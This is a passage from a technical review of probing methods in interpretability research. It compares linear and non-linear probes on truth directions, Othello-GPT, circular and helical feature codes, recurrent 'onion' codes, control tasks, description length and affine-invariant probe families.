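Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how prominent truth is in different tasks. They wrote true and false statements of increasing difficulty and trained a separate linear probe for each task on activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then calculated how much of the variance lay along the probe's direction, and how much lay along the most variable direction at right angles to it. These are the results for layer 25 of 32:

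| Task | Truth direction | Largest other direction |
|---|---|---|
| City in a country | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| The same with "not" | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| Number of two cities in a country | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| Number of five cities in a country | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| Numbers of six cities in two countries | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| Sum with one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% |
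| Sum with two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| Sum with three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% |

For two of the simple city tasks, truth accounts for more variance than any direction orthogonal to it, so a PCA plot should show it clearly. For sums with three operations, another direction accounts for 57 times as much variance as truth. Someone who tested only city statements could easily conclude that truth is one of the main things a model's activations encode, but they might not see it at all if they tested only arithmetic.

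Sums with one operation still separate well at this layer, although their truth direction holds only 1.01% of the variance. For statements about five cities, the direction holds slightly more, 1.12%, but the probe has an AUC of only 0.82.

Poulis and colleagues found that a truth direction from one setting often fails in another:

- **Layer.** A probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements, however, its AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means that it ranked them almost exactly backwards. It worked for both kinds only from the middle layers on. Truth in arithmetic became readable much later than truth in simple facts.
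- **Prompt.** Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it turned the truth direction for simple facts almost at right angles to the original. It also improved some transfers, such as those from sums with two operations to city facts.
- **Difficulty.** A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on statements about five, against 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements themselves. Most of the decline came as soon as the list had three cities. With only two, the model may be able to check each city without counting.

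These results are evidence against a single truth direction that works everywhere, but they are weaker evidence on whether the model encodes truth in the harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token and acknowledge that the information might be non-linear or spread over several tokens. They also didn't examine the model's own answers, so they can't rule out that it was unable to solve the harder problems. They trained each arithmetic probe on 700 examples in 4,096 dimensions, which makes a faint direction hard to estimate.

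### Relabelling until a line appears

The Othello case could encourage researchers to keep changing the labels until a linear probe succeeds. Some labels will always work, because any hyperplane through the activations divides them into two groups that a linear probe can separate perfectly, whether or not the groups mean anything. Even sensible labels can appear to work by chance. If a researcher tries 20 sets of labels that are unrelated to the activations, and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

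The habit would also make the linear representation hypothesis impossible to refute, because its supporters could answer every failed probe by saying the researcher had probed for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They suggest that which feature counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder".

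To meet this objection, new labels have to predict results that played no part in choosing them. The labels mine, yours and empty do this well. They follow from a single fixed rule, which swaps black and white on alternate moves, so researchers could not keep adjusting them until the probe worked. A probe trained with these labels was 99.6% accurate on unseen games. Nanda's probe for black's turns also worked on white's turns once the labels were swapped, though less well in the corners of the board. Nanda's team found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's, which is expected if the network computes ownership. Before these results, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP probe was computing on an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected a truly non-linear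 representation.

The interventions are the strongest test because the two sets of labels imply different effects. Adding a "black" direction should make a disc black regardless of whose turn it is, while adding the "mine" direction should make it black on black's turns and white on white's turns. Nanda's team used the second rule and averaged only 0.10 errors per position. No experiment of this kind could settle the gravity example. Distance and squared distance determine each other, so they imply the same effects and the choice between them is only one of description.

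## When the model itself does not encode the concept linearly

A linear probe can fail even with correct labels, plentiful examples and the best possible weights, because the network may store the concept in a form that no flat boundary can divide. This diagnosis turned out to be wrong for Othello-GPT, but a small network from a 2026 puzzle contains a clear case. Researchers have also reported circular, helical and magnitude-based codes in language and sequence models, though a flat boundary can still separate many of the concepts stored in these ways.

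### A feature that seven successful probes make conspicuous

The puzzle comes from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. It consists of a small classifier that detects eight properties of a short text: whether it mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and what its sentiment is. A standard text encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and five more layers turn those into a separate probability for each property. The network is over 95% accurate on all eight.

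The task is to find the property that the network does not encode linearly in the 64 activations after its second layer. One solver trained a linear probe and an MLP probe for each property. For seven properties, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the MLP probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the linear probe 0.487, which is no better than guessing.

This pattern rules out most measurement errors. The same kind of linear probe succeeded seven times on the same texts and the same layer, so the sample and settings were adequate. The MLP also succeeded, so the labels match something in the activations. The network must also use that information, because each later layer computes only from the one before it, and the final answers about countries are accurate.

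The solver then tested several explanations. The first and simplest was that "country" might be a combination of other labels, such as the exclusive-or of "food" and "person", as with the disc colours in Othello. The solver compared "country" with the AND, OR and exclusive-or of each of the 21 pairs of other properties. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with "country" on 51.2% of the texts, about what chance would give. The solver did not test combinations of three or more properties.

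Next, the solver checked whether the texts that mention a country form a single cluster, by assigning each activation to the nearer of the two class means. This was 49.5% accurate, and the solver concluded that there was no such cluster. But this method is itself a linear probe, because the points at equal distances from two means form a hyperplane. It would fail even if the country texts formed a tight ball with the other texts all around it, because the two means would then coincide.

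Vector length explained part of the pattern. Activation vectors for texts that mention a country were shorter on average, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.79. An earlier PCA plot had suggested this. No line could separate the classes, but the country texts clustered near the centre and the others spread outwards.

To find out which directions mattered, the solver trained a quadratic probe on the first eight principal components. It had an AUC of 0.973. The quadratic part of such a probe's score is xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix, and it can be rewritten as a sum over eight directions at right angles to each other:

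xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + … + λ₈(q₈·x)²

Each λ is the weight on the squared distance from zero along one direction. One of the eight, at −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. If all eight had been similar, only the overall distance from the centre would have mattered. The direction with the largest weight gave an AUC of 0.944 on its own and had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction of the "food" probe. The solver then used only the square of each activation's projection onto the food direction, which gave an AUC of 0.976 for "country".

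The network therefore stores two properties along one direction. The sign of the projection indicates whether the text mentions food, and a projection close to zero indicates that it mentions a country. A correlation between the two can't explain this, because all four combinations were about equally common among the 1,500 texts. A simplified version has just four positions:

| Text mentions | Position along the food direction | Position squared |
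|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 9 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| Food only | 3 | 9 |

Suppose one class has the values −1 and 1, and the other has −3 and 3. Any threshold that puts −1 and 1 on the same side also puts −3 or 3 there, so no threshold separates the classes. A difference-of-means probe has no direction to use, since both classes have a mean of zero. Squaring the values gives 1 for the first class and 9 for the second, which a threshold of 5 separates.

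The linear probe's failure thus accurately reflected how this layer encodes the concept. We can't infer from this network how often such codes arise, because it comes from a puzzle and may have been chosen or built to contain a nonlinear code.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known exception in language models, features arranged in a circle, is less of a problem for probes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They trained sparse autoencoders, grouped the resulting directions by similarity and plotted the activations each group could reconstruct. The days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in one group, and the months did in another. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the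 first reflected the intensity of the feature, so a standard plot of the first two could have missed them.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the points

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d numbers the days from 0 to 6. They then moved an activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of it to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day.

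Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. To detect Wednesday, a linear probe can use the direction from the centre to Wednesday. Wednesday scores 1, its neighbours score cos(51.4°) = 0.62 and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest. The same method works for any other day, and a line can also separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the others.

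A probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", however, must fail in this plane, because no line can put Monday and Wednesday on one side and Tuesday and Thursday on the other. If one did, the segment from Monday to Wednesday would lie entirely on the first side and the segment from Tuesday to Thursday entirely on the second, which is impossible because the two segments cross. Cover's formula shows that a line can separate 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 of the 128 possible labellings of the seven days.

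Even the other 84 labellings may be separable in the full activation space. Seven points in general position in six or more dimensions are linearly separable under every labelling, so small differences between the days outside the plane could be enough. The curvature ceiling described earlier would matter only if the noise were large compared with the circle. The circle is evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but it doesn't mean that a linear probe will fail. Engels and colleagues call the feature linear because it lies in a flat subspace, and non-linear because this subspace has more than one dimension.

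Days arranged in a circle are easier to separate if they form seven compact clusters, with gaps for a boundary, than if they form a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very late" on a given day moved the activation towards the next day, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined this in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states instead. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

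Almost all the variation due to clock time lay outside the circle's plane. When Gupta and colleagues pushed an activation halfway towards a neighbouring day, the model's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction from "early" to "late" outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, which a linear probe could use.

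Gupta and colleagues also analysed 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the circle, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so a probe restricted to the circle's plane would often confuse them. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. A linear probe on the full activations might achieve something similar if the shift can be estimated from other dimensions, just as Fisher's discriminant used a second coordinate to remove the noise from the first.

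### Numbers on a helix

With numbers, separability depends even more on the grouping. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a from 0 to 99. They fitted the activation as a linear function of nine terms:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

As a increases, the first term moves steadily along a line while the others go around circles, tracing a kind of helix. To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted one for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 using the real activation and 6.13 using the top nine principal components.

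A linear probe can combine the nine terms with any weights. The first term is enough to detect numbers above 50. The helix also lets a probe separate even numbers from odd ones, because cos(πa) is 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one. No threshold on a plain number line could do this, since even and odd numbers alternate. Numbers that end in 7 share one of the ten points on the circle with period 10, so a line can separate them from the rest, just as it separates Wednesday from the other days.

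No linear probe can separate multiples of 3 from other numbers on this helix. The numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 all end in 0, so the terms with periods 2, 5 and 10 are the same for all of them. Across these numbers, the probe's score is therefore a straight line plus one wave with a period of 100, which can cross zero at most three times between 0 and 90. It would have to cross six times to separate the multiples of 3, because 0, 30, 60 and 90 are multiples of 3 and the numbers between them are not.

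This proof applies only to the helix. In tests on integer division, multiplication and a simple equation, the helix restored less of the right answer than the same number of principal components did. The activations may therefore contain other information about numbers, which a probe for multiples of 3 might detect.

### Codes based on magnitude

The clearest failure of linear separability in a sequence model comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store everything they remember in a single list of numbers, the state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Even the smallest, with 48 numbers in its state, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

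The smallest networks store a token in the same direction whatever its position, but at a scale that shrinks with each later position. This is called an "onion" representation, because the network can read each token only after removing the larger ones.

A version with three tokens shows why a linear probe fails. Let each token be +1 or −1, and let the state be

state = first + second/2 + third/4

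A state of 1.25 is positive, so the first token is +1. Subtracting it leaves 0.25, so the second token is also +1. Subtracting the second token's contribution of 0.5 leaves −0.25, so the third token is −1. A linear probe has to read each token from the state in one step. A threshold at zero always gives the first token, but the second token's sign goes −, −, +, +, −, −, +, + as the state rises from its lowest value to its highest, so the best threshold is right in six of the eight cases. The third token's sign alternates, and the best threshold for it is right in only five.

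Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the trained networks encode a sequence. For each one, they edited the network's state to replace some of the tokens and checked whether the network then produced the altered sequence. In the first hypothesis, each position has its own linear subspace, and in the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. In the third, each token has a direction, which is added to the state at a scale set by the token's position.

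| Size of the state | Single tokens | Pairs of tokens | Scaled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With a state of 64 numbers, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary MLP could decode the sequence, but a probe designed to remove one token at a time was 98% accurate.

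The largest networks had room for a separate subspace for each position and used it, so lack of space is a plausible cause of the magnitude-based code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models could face similar pressure, because they have to represent an enormous number of features in comparatively few dimensions. But their experiments didn't include transformers, and a code that gives access to tokens only in a fixed order would be of little use for most tasks.

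### Separability during a computation

A network can also make a concept more or less separable as it works. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked the activations of Ministral 3 8B Reasoning while it solved 256 logical expressions step by step. Each expression was a tree in which every node combined two true or false values using AND, OR or exclusive-or. The model got every node right in 98% of the largest trees, which had 31 nodes.

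With 256 points in thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any labels, so the team needed to measure how easily it does so. They used a quantity called manifold capacity:

capacity = 2 / N*

N* is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which the activations can be randomly projected with the two classes still separable. For random labels, N* is about half the number of points, or 128, by Cover's theorem, which gives a capacity of 0.016. If 20 dimensions were enough, the capacity would be 0.1.

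The capacity for a node's answer rose sharply just before the model wrote that answer, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the answer for the next node up the tree. Linear probes barely showed the fall, with accuracy staying above 90% while the model worked on the next two nodes. The same rise and fall appeared in other models and in a task where the model decided from a written description whether an applicant met a set of criteria.

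Chun and colleagues distinguish between retention, which probe accuracy measures, and readiness for further computation, which they think capacity measures. The second peak occurred even when the prompt made the model write asterisks in place of the earlier values, so the model wasn't just preparing to write those values again. The timing fits their interpretation, but reducing the capacity and checking whether the reasoning gets worse would test it directly.

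One direction separated a node's answers when the model first computed them, and a different direction separated them when the model reused them. A probe trained at the first point could therefore fail at the second, even though the classes were separable at both.

### How much the linear view can absorb

Supporters of the linear view can reply that finer features may be linear even if the one under study is not. The recurrent networks provide some support for this. With a state of 256 numbers, replacing single tokens through linear subspaces worked only 18% of the time, but replacing pairs worked 97%. A separate linear probe can also pick out each of the seven days on the weekday circle.

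The reply even partly applies to the puzzle. In the simplified version, a threshold of 2 picks out the texts that mention only food, and a threshold of −2 those that mention neither food nor a country. A text mentions a country exactly when it belongs to neither group. We could therefore say that the network encodes two finer features linearly and "country" only through their absence. But we chose this description after the probe had failed, so it would need an independent test like the one the new Othello labels passed. In the smallest recurrent networks, neither single tokens nor pairs had linear subspaces.

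Garg and colleagues quote another argument for linear encoding from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that popularised the linear representation hypothesis. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, but not a non-linear one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) adds that transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which may favour storing information in the direction of the activations rather than their length.

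This argument is strongest at the last layer. The puzzle network computes each final probability from a weighted sum of its last hidden activations, so "country" must be almost perfectly separable there. Earlier layers have more freedom. If p is the projection onto the food direction, two neurons that replace negative values with zero can compute its distance from zero:

max(0, p) + max(0, −p) = |p|

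The layer after that needs only a threshold, so a non-linear code adds a step for the network but doesn't make the concept unusable. The extra step is hard to avoid, since Garg and colleagues prove that giving a linear probe a threshold and a non-linear output, like those of a single neuron, does not greatly increase the number of features that a layer can make readable. We might expect networks to use non-linear codes mainly when space is short or when they don't need the concept straight away.

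In their survey, Lee and colleagues tabulate the evidence by model, layer and feature. In twelve entries, researchers report linear representations, for example of sentiment, political perspective and the locations of places. In five, they report circles, spirals or other shapes. In the remaining entry, researchers found a linear map for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their CEOs.

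These counts don't measure how common non-linear codes are, because researchers choose which features to study and mostly look for them with linear tools. The table also doesn't show which concepts linear probes can read. It lists the weekday circle as non-linear, but under Lee and colleagues' own definition, a probe can compute several weighted sums and choose the largest. Seven such sums, one for each day, would identify every point on the circle.

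Lee and colleagues say the strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, can be refuted, and they cite the onion and the circle as counterexamples. Braun calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak hypothesis, that some features are linear, has ample support but is very hard to refute, because anyone can exclude a failed case from the "some". Finding that a feature is linear in one model also doesn't guarantee that it will be linear in the next. The narrower claims that Lee and colleagues call for, about one feature in one model, layer and dataset, are easier to refute. A failed linear probe refutes such a claim if no other weights would have done better. For example, the claim that the puzzle network encodes "country" linearly after its second layer is false.

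## Does a non-linear probe show what the model represents?

When a linear probe fails, researchers often train a non-linear one, such as an MLP, on the same activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain some information about the concept. Some researchers hold that a probe should extract all the information it can, so the strongest probe is best. Others object that a strong probe may compute the concept itself from simpler features, in which case its success is weaker evidence about what the model represents.

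### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as the measurement of mutual information. This is the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces the uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If q is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, the expected value of −log₂ q on new examples equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the probe's errors. The penalty is never negative, so a weak probe underestimates how much information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a closer estimate.

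For example, Pimentel and colleagues trained MLPs to predict the part of speech of each word (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of a multilingual version of BERT. In English, the activations reduced the uncertainty about the label from 3.61 bits to at most 0.23 bits, so they contain at least 3.38 bits of information about it. On this view, saying that the probe learned the task is no different from saying that the activations encode the answer.

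Pimentel and colleagues also prove an awkward consequence of this reasoning. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle a probe could recover a whole sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and all we would learn from a perfect probe is something about English rather than BERT.

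Real probes can miss information that the activations contain. Pimentel's team compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet in six of the 11 languages, the team's estimate of this information was slightly lower for BERT, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best on validation data. The probes had trouble extracting the information from a limited sample. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study "ease of extraction", but they don't define it.

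### A probe that does the calculation itself

Suppose a network receives a picture of a multiplication, such as 3 × 4, and has to draw the answer. Its early layers recognise the digits and a later layer multiplies them. We probe a layer where the network has recognised both digits but not yet multiplied them. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so an MLP probe with enough examples can learn the multiplication table itself and predict the product. We might then conclude that the network multiplies the digits several layers earlier than it does.

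A linear probe can't make this mistake if each digit has its own directions, because changing b from 0 to 1 raises the product by a but changes a linear score by the same amount whatever a is. The linear probe would become accurate only once the network had multiplied the digits, which is the main argument for simple probes. The MLP probe that read disc colours from Othello-GPT probably did a similar computation itself, combining whose turn it was with who owned the disc.

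A linear probe also does some computation of its own, though much less than a non-linear one. If the picture showed 3 + 4 and the layer encoded each digit's value along a direction, a linear probe could get the sum, 7, from a weighted sum of the activations before the network had added anything.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. They then built a control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of "dog" might count as a verb, for instance, whatever the sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its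 tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains only 0.1 percentage points on the real tags but is far better at memorising, so its small advantage may come from the extra capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removes much of that capacity while barely lowering accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, did not consistently help.

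Low selectivity is not always a reason to reject a probe. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. Their simplest probe was 89.0% accurate, and an MLP with two hidden layers was 93.9% accurate. The MLP was still more accurate after they tuned both probes for selectivity. They concluded that some of the syntactic information is not available to the simpler probe.

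The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had combined the word's plural ending with its status as a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe still makes fewer errors overall. They also object to penalising memorisation, since people memorise much of their language too.

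Another objection is that a high control score may partly reflect how easy it is to read the word from the activation. An activation that identifies the word already contains all that the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot encode a random task. In that paper, a probe that obtains the tags by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although another test suggested the opposite.

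Control tasks also cannot detect when a probe combines a few features. Two hidden units are enough to compute an exclusive-or, as in the Othello example, but they can memorise very few random tags. A tiny MLP could therefore be highly selective and still compute the concept itself.

Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 review. The control has to test for the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat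 this control in all 50 comparisons, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone cannot explain their success.

### Description length

Two probes can be equally accurate even though one learned the rule from very little data and the other needed most of it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference as the length of a message. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that a shared probe gives to the correct label. A good probe reduces the bits needed for the labels, but the message length also has to include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

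In the online version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any prediction, both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If there are K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

t₁·log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ q over all later examples

Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes one bit per label. If a probe trained on the first 100 labels gives every later label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 need 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If a second probe is no better than guessing until it has seen 500 labels, and then also gives each label a probability of 0.9, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but encoding the labels with the second takes more than twice as many bits.

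In the variational version, Alice sends the probe's weights directly, each only as precisely as necessary, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. The two versions gave similar results when Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large MLP. At the first layer, the MLP was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The variational message took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, compared with roughly 5,000 for sending the tags without the activations. At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter message. When Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe, the message lengths changed much less than accuracy did.

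Description length thus measures ease of extraction without requiring a choice between a weak probe and a strong one. Its limits are similar to those of control tasks, because a rule can be easy to learn even if the network never applies it. For example, if a layer clearly encodes two features, an MLP may learn their exclusive-or from few examples and with few weights. The description length is then short even though the network has not computed the exclusive-or.

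### Probes on untrained networks

A random-network baseline subtracts the score the same probe gets on an untrained copy of the network. This removes the part of the score that comes from the input and the architecture alone.

Probes can score well even on untrained networks. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Conneau and colleagues in which linear probes on untrained networks were up to 80.7% accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive. Presumably the random layers preserved enough information about words such as "awful" for the probes to use. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on untrained models clearly beat always choosing the most common label, but did far worse than probes on trained models. The untrained models relied on the identity of the word being labelled.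 Altering or shuffling the rest of the sentence did not affect their scores the way it affected trained models' scores.

The subtraction isn't exact, because training can make some information harder to read. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. An MLP identified parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from the trained layer and 97.1% from the untrained network, which suggests that the trained layer added nothing. But selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and 1.6 for the untrained network. Probes on the untrained network could more easily identify each word and memorise its usual tag, while probes on the trained layer seem to have relied more on grammatical information.

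A large difference in probe accuracy between the trained and untrained networks doesn't show which feature training produced. In the multiplication network, training makes the digits easy to read. An MLP probe might then predict the product from the trained layer and fail on an untrained one, even though the trained layer hasn't computed the product.

### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

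Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, take a different approach and ask which probes would make sense if the coordinates of the activations were arbitrary. Suppose two language models always give every possible next token the same score. Both compute these scores from their last activations with a linear formula. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, one model's last activations x can be converted into the other's by an affine map:

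x′ = Ax + b

The invertible matrix A can rotate, stretch and shear the space, and b shifts it. The two models behave identically, so a concept that is readable in one should be readable in the other. Lee and Kondor therefore require that for every probe in a family and every affine map, the family also contains a probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates.

They also require the family to be simple, meaning that any weighted sum of its probes must belong to it and a finite number of weights must be enough to specify each probe. The only families that meet both requirements, apart from the trivial one that always outputs zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes. Degree 2 adds the squares of all coordinates and the products of all pairs, degree 3 adds products of three, and so on.

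Quadratic probes that use only a few selected products stop working when the coordinates change, because the change spreads one product over many others. In one test, Lee and Kondor fitted such a probe with 50 terms and then changed the coordinates. With the same 50 terms, its predictions became much worse than guessing the average. A full quadratic probe scored almost exactly the same as before the change.

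MLPs of a fixed size fail the simplicity requirement, because the sum of two MLPs generally needs more hidden units than either has. They do meet the coordinate requirement, since their first layer can absorb any affine map. Someone who rejects the simplicity requirement therefore has no reason to exclude them.

The result applies to families of probes, but the probe that training produces can still depend on the coordinates. Fisher's discriminant gives the same scores after any affine map, apart from a constant. The difference-of-means probe does not, because stretching a coordinate also increases that coordinate's weight. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also depends on the coordinates.

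A full quadratic probe on 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million weights, so Lee and Kondor also use a cheaper form with a single product:

(v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + a linear probe

They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, as "dogs" and "bark" do. They first trained 30 linear probes for simple grammatical features, applied each one to both words, and combined the 60 scores. In three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, a linear combination reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76, and the form with one product reached 0.90 to 0.96.

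This experiment also shows that a probe can compute a concept itself. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences to stop the probe from recognising sentences. The model never processed the two words together, so it could not have represented whether they agreed. The probe computed agreement from the grammatical number of each word.

Affine invariance therefore doesn't tell us which degree to use. A quadratic probe can detect "country" in the BlueDot network, which stores that concept in a non-linear form, but it could also detect disc colours in Othello-GPT by multiplying two linear features. Lee and Kondor also acknowledge that the argument about coordinates is exact only at the last layer. Most probing takes place in the middle layers.

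### Comparisons from 2026

Three studies from 2026 compared linear and non-linear probes on language models. In November, Bhandari and colleagues published the experiment described earlier, in which they appended "True" or "False" to a model's answer and probed whether the added word was right. They trained the probes on TriviaQA questions and also tested them on two other datasets. Each table cell gives the best linear probe's AUC, then the MLP's.

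| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.711 / 0.759 | 0.703 / 0.745 | 0.558 / 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.610 / 0.687 | 0.633 / 0.710 | 0.661 / 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.632 / 0.732 | 0.671 / 0.678 | 0.672 / 0.573 |

The MLP scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than Fisher's discriminant on TriviaQA and did better in five of the six transfers to other datasets. Part of the original gap came from fitting Fisher's discriminant to too few examples, and using all the data closed 41% of it in Llama and 25% in Qwen. Shrinkage then added almost nothing, so errors in the estimated covariance cannot explain the rest.

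The labels could explain the MLP's advantage, because they are an exclusive-or of the added word and the correctness of the answer. If the activations encoded only the word and the correctness, each along its own direction and with the same noise throughout, any linear probe would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. The linear probes did better than that, so some of the agreement between word and answer must be linearly readable from the activations. The MLP's extra 0.05 to 0.10 may come from further information about this agreement in the activations, or the MLP may be combining the word and the correctness itself. Researchers could test this by training separate linear probes for answers followed by "True" and answers followed by "False", much as Nanda did for odd and even moves in Othello.

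Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of someone turning left or right in a room. Linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were less accurate on the direction the person ended up facing. MLP probes were more accurate, though the paper doesn't say by how much. The comparisons between models and layers did not change. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did better than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

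This supports using linear probes to compare models, as Yang and colleagues did. It helps less in judging how well a model encodes the final direction, because that depends on the size of the gap. An MLP that can read all the turns might also add them up itself.

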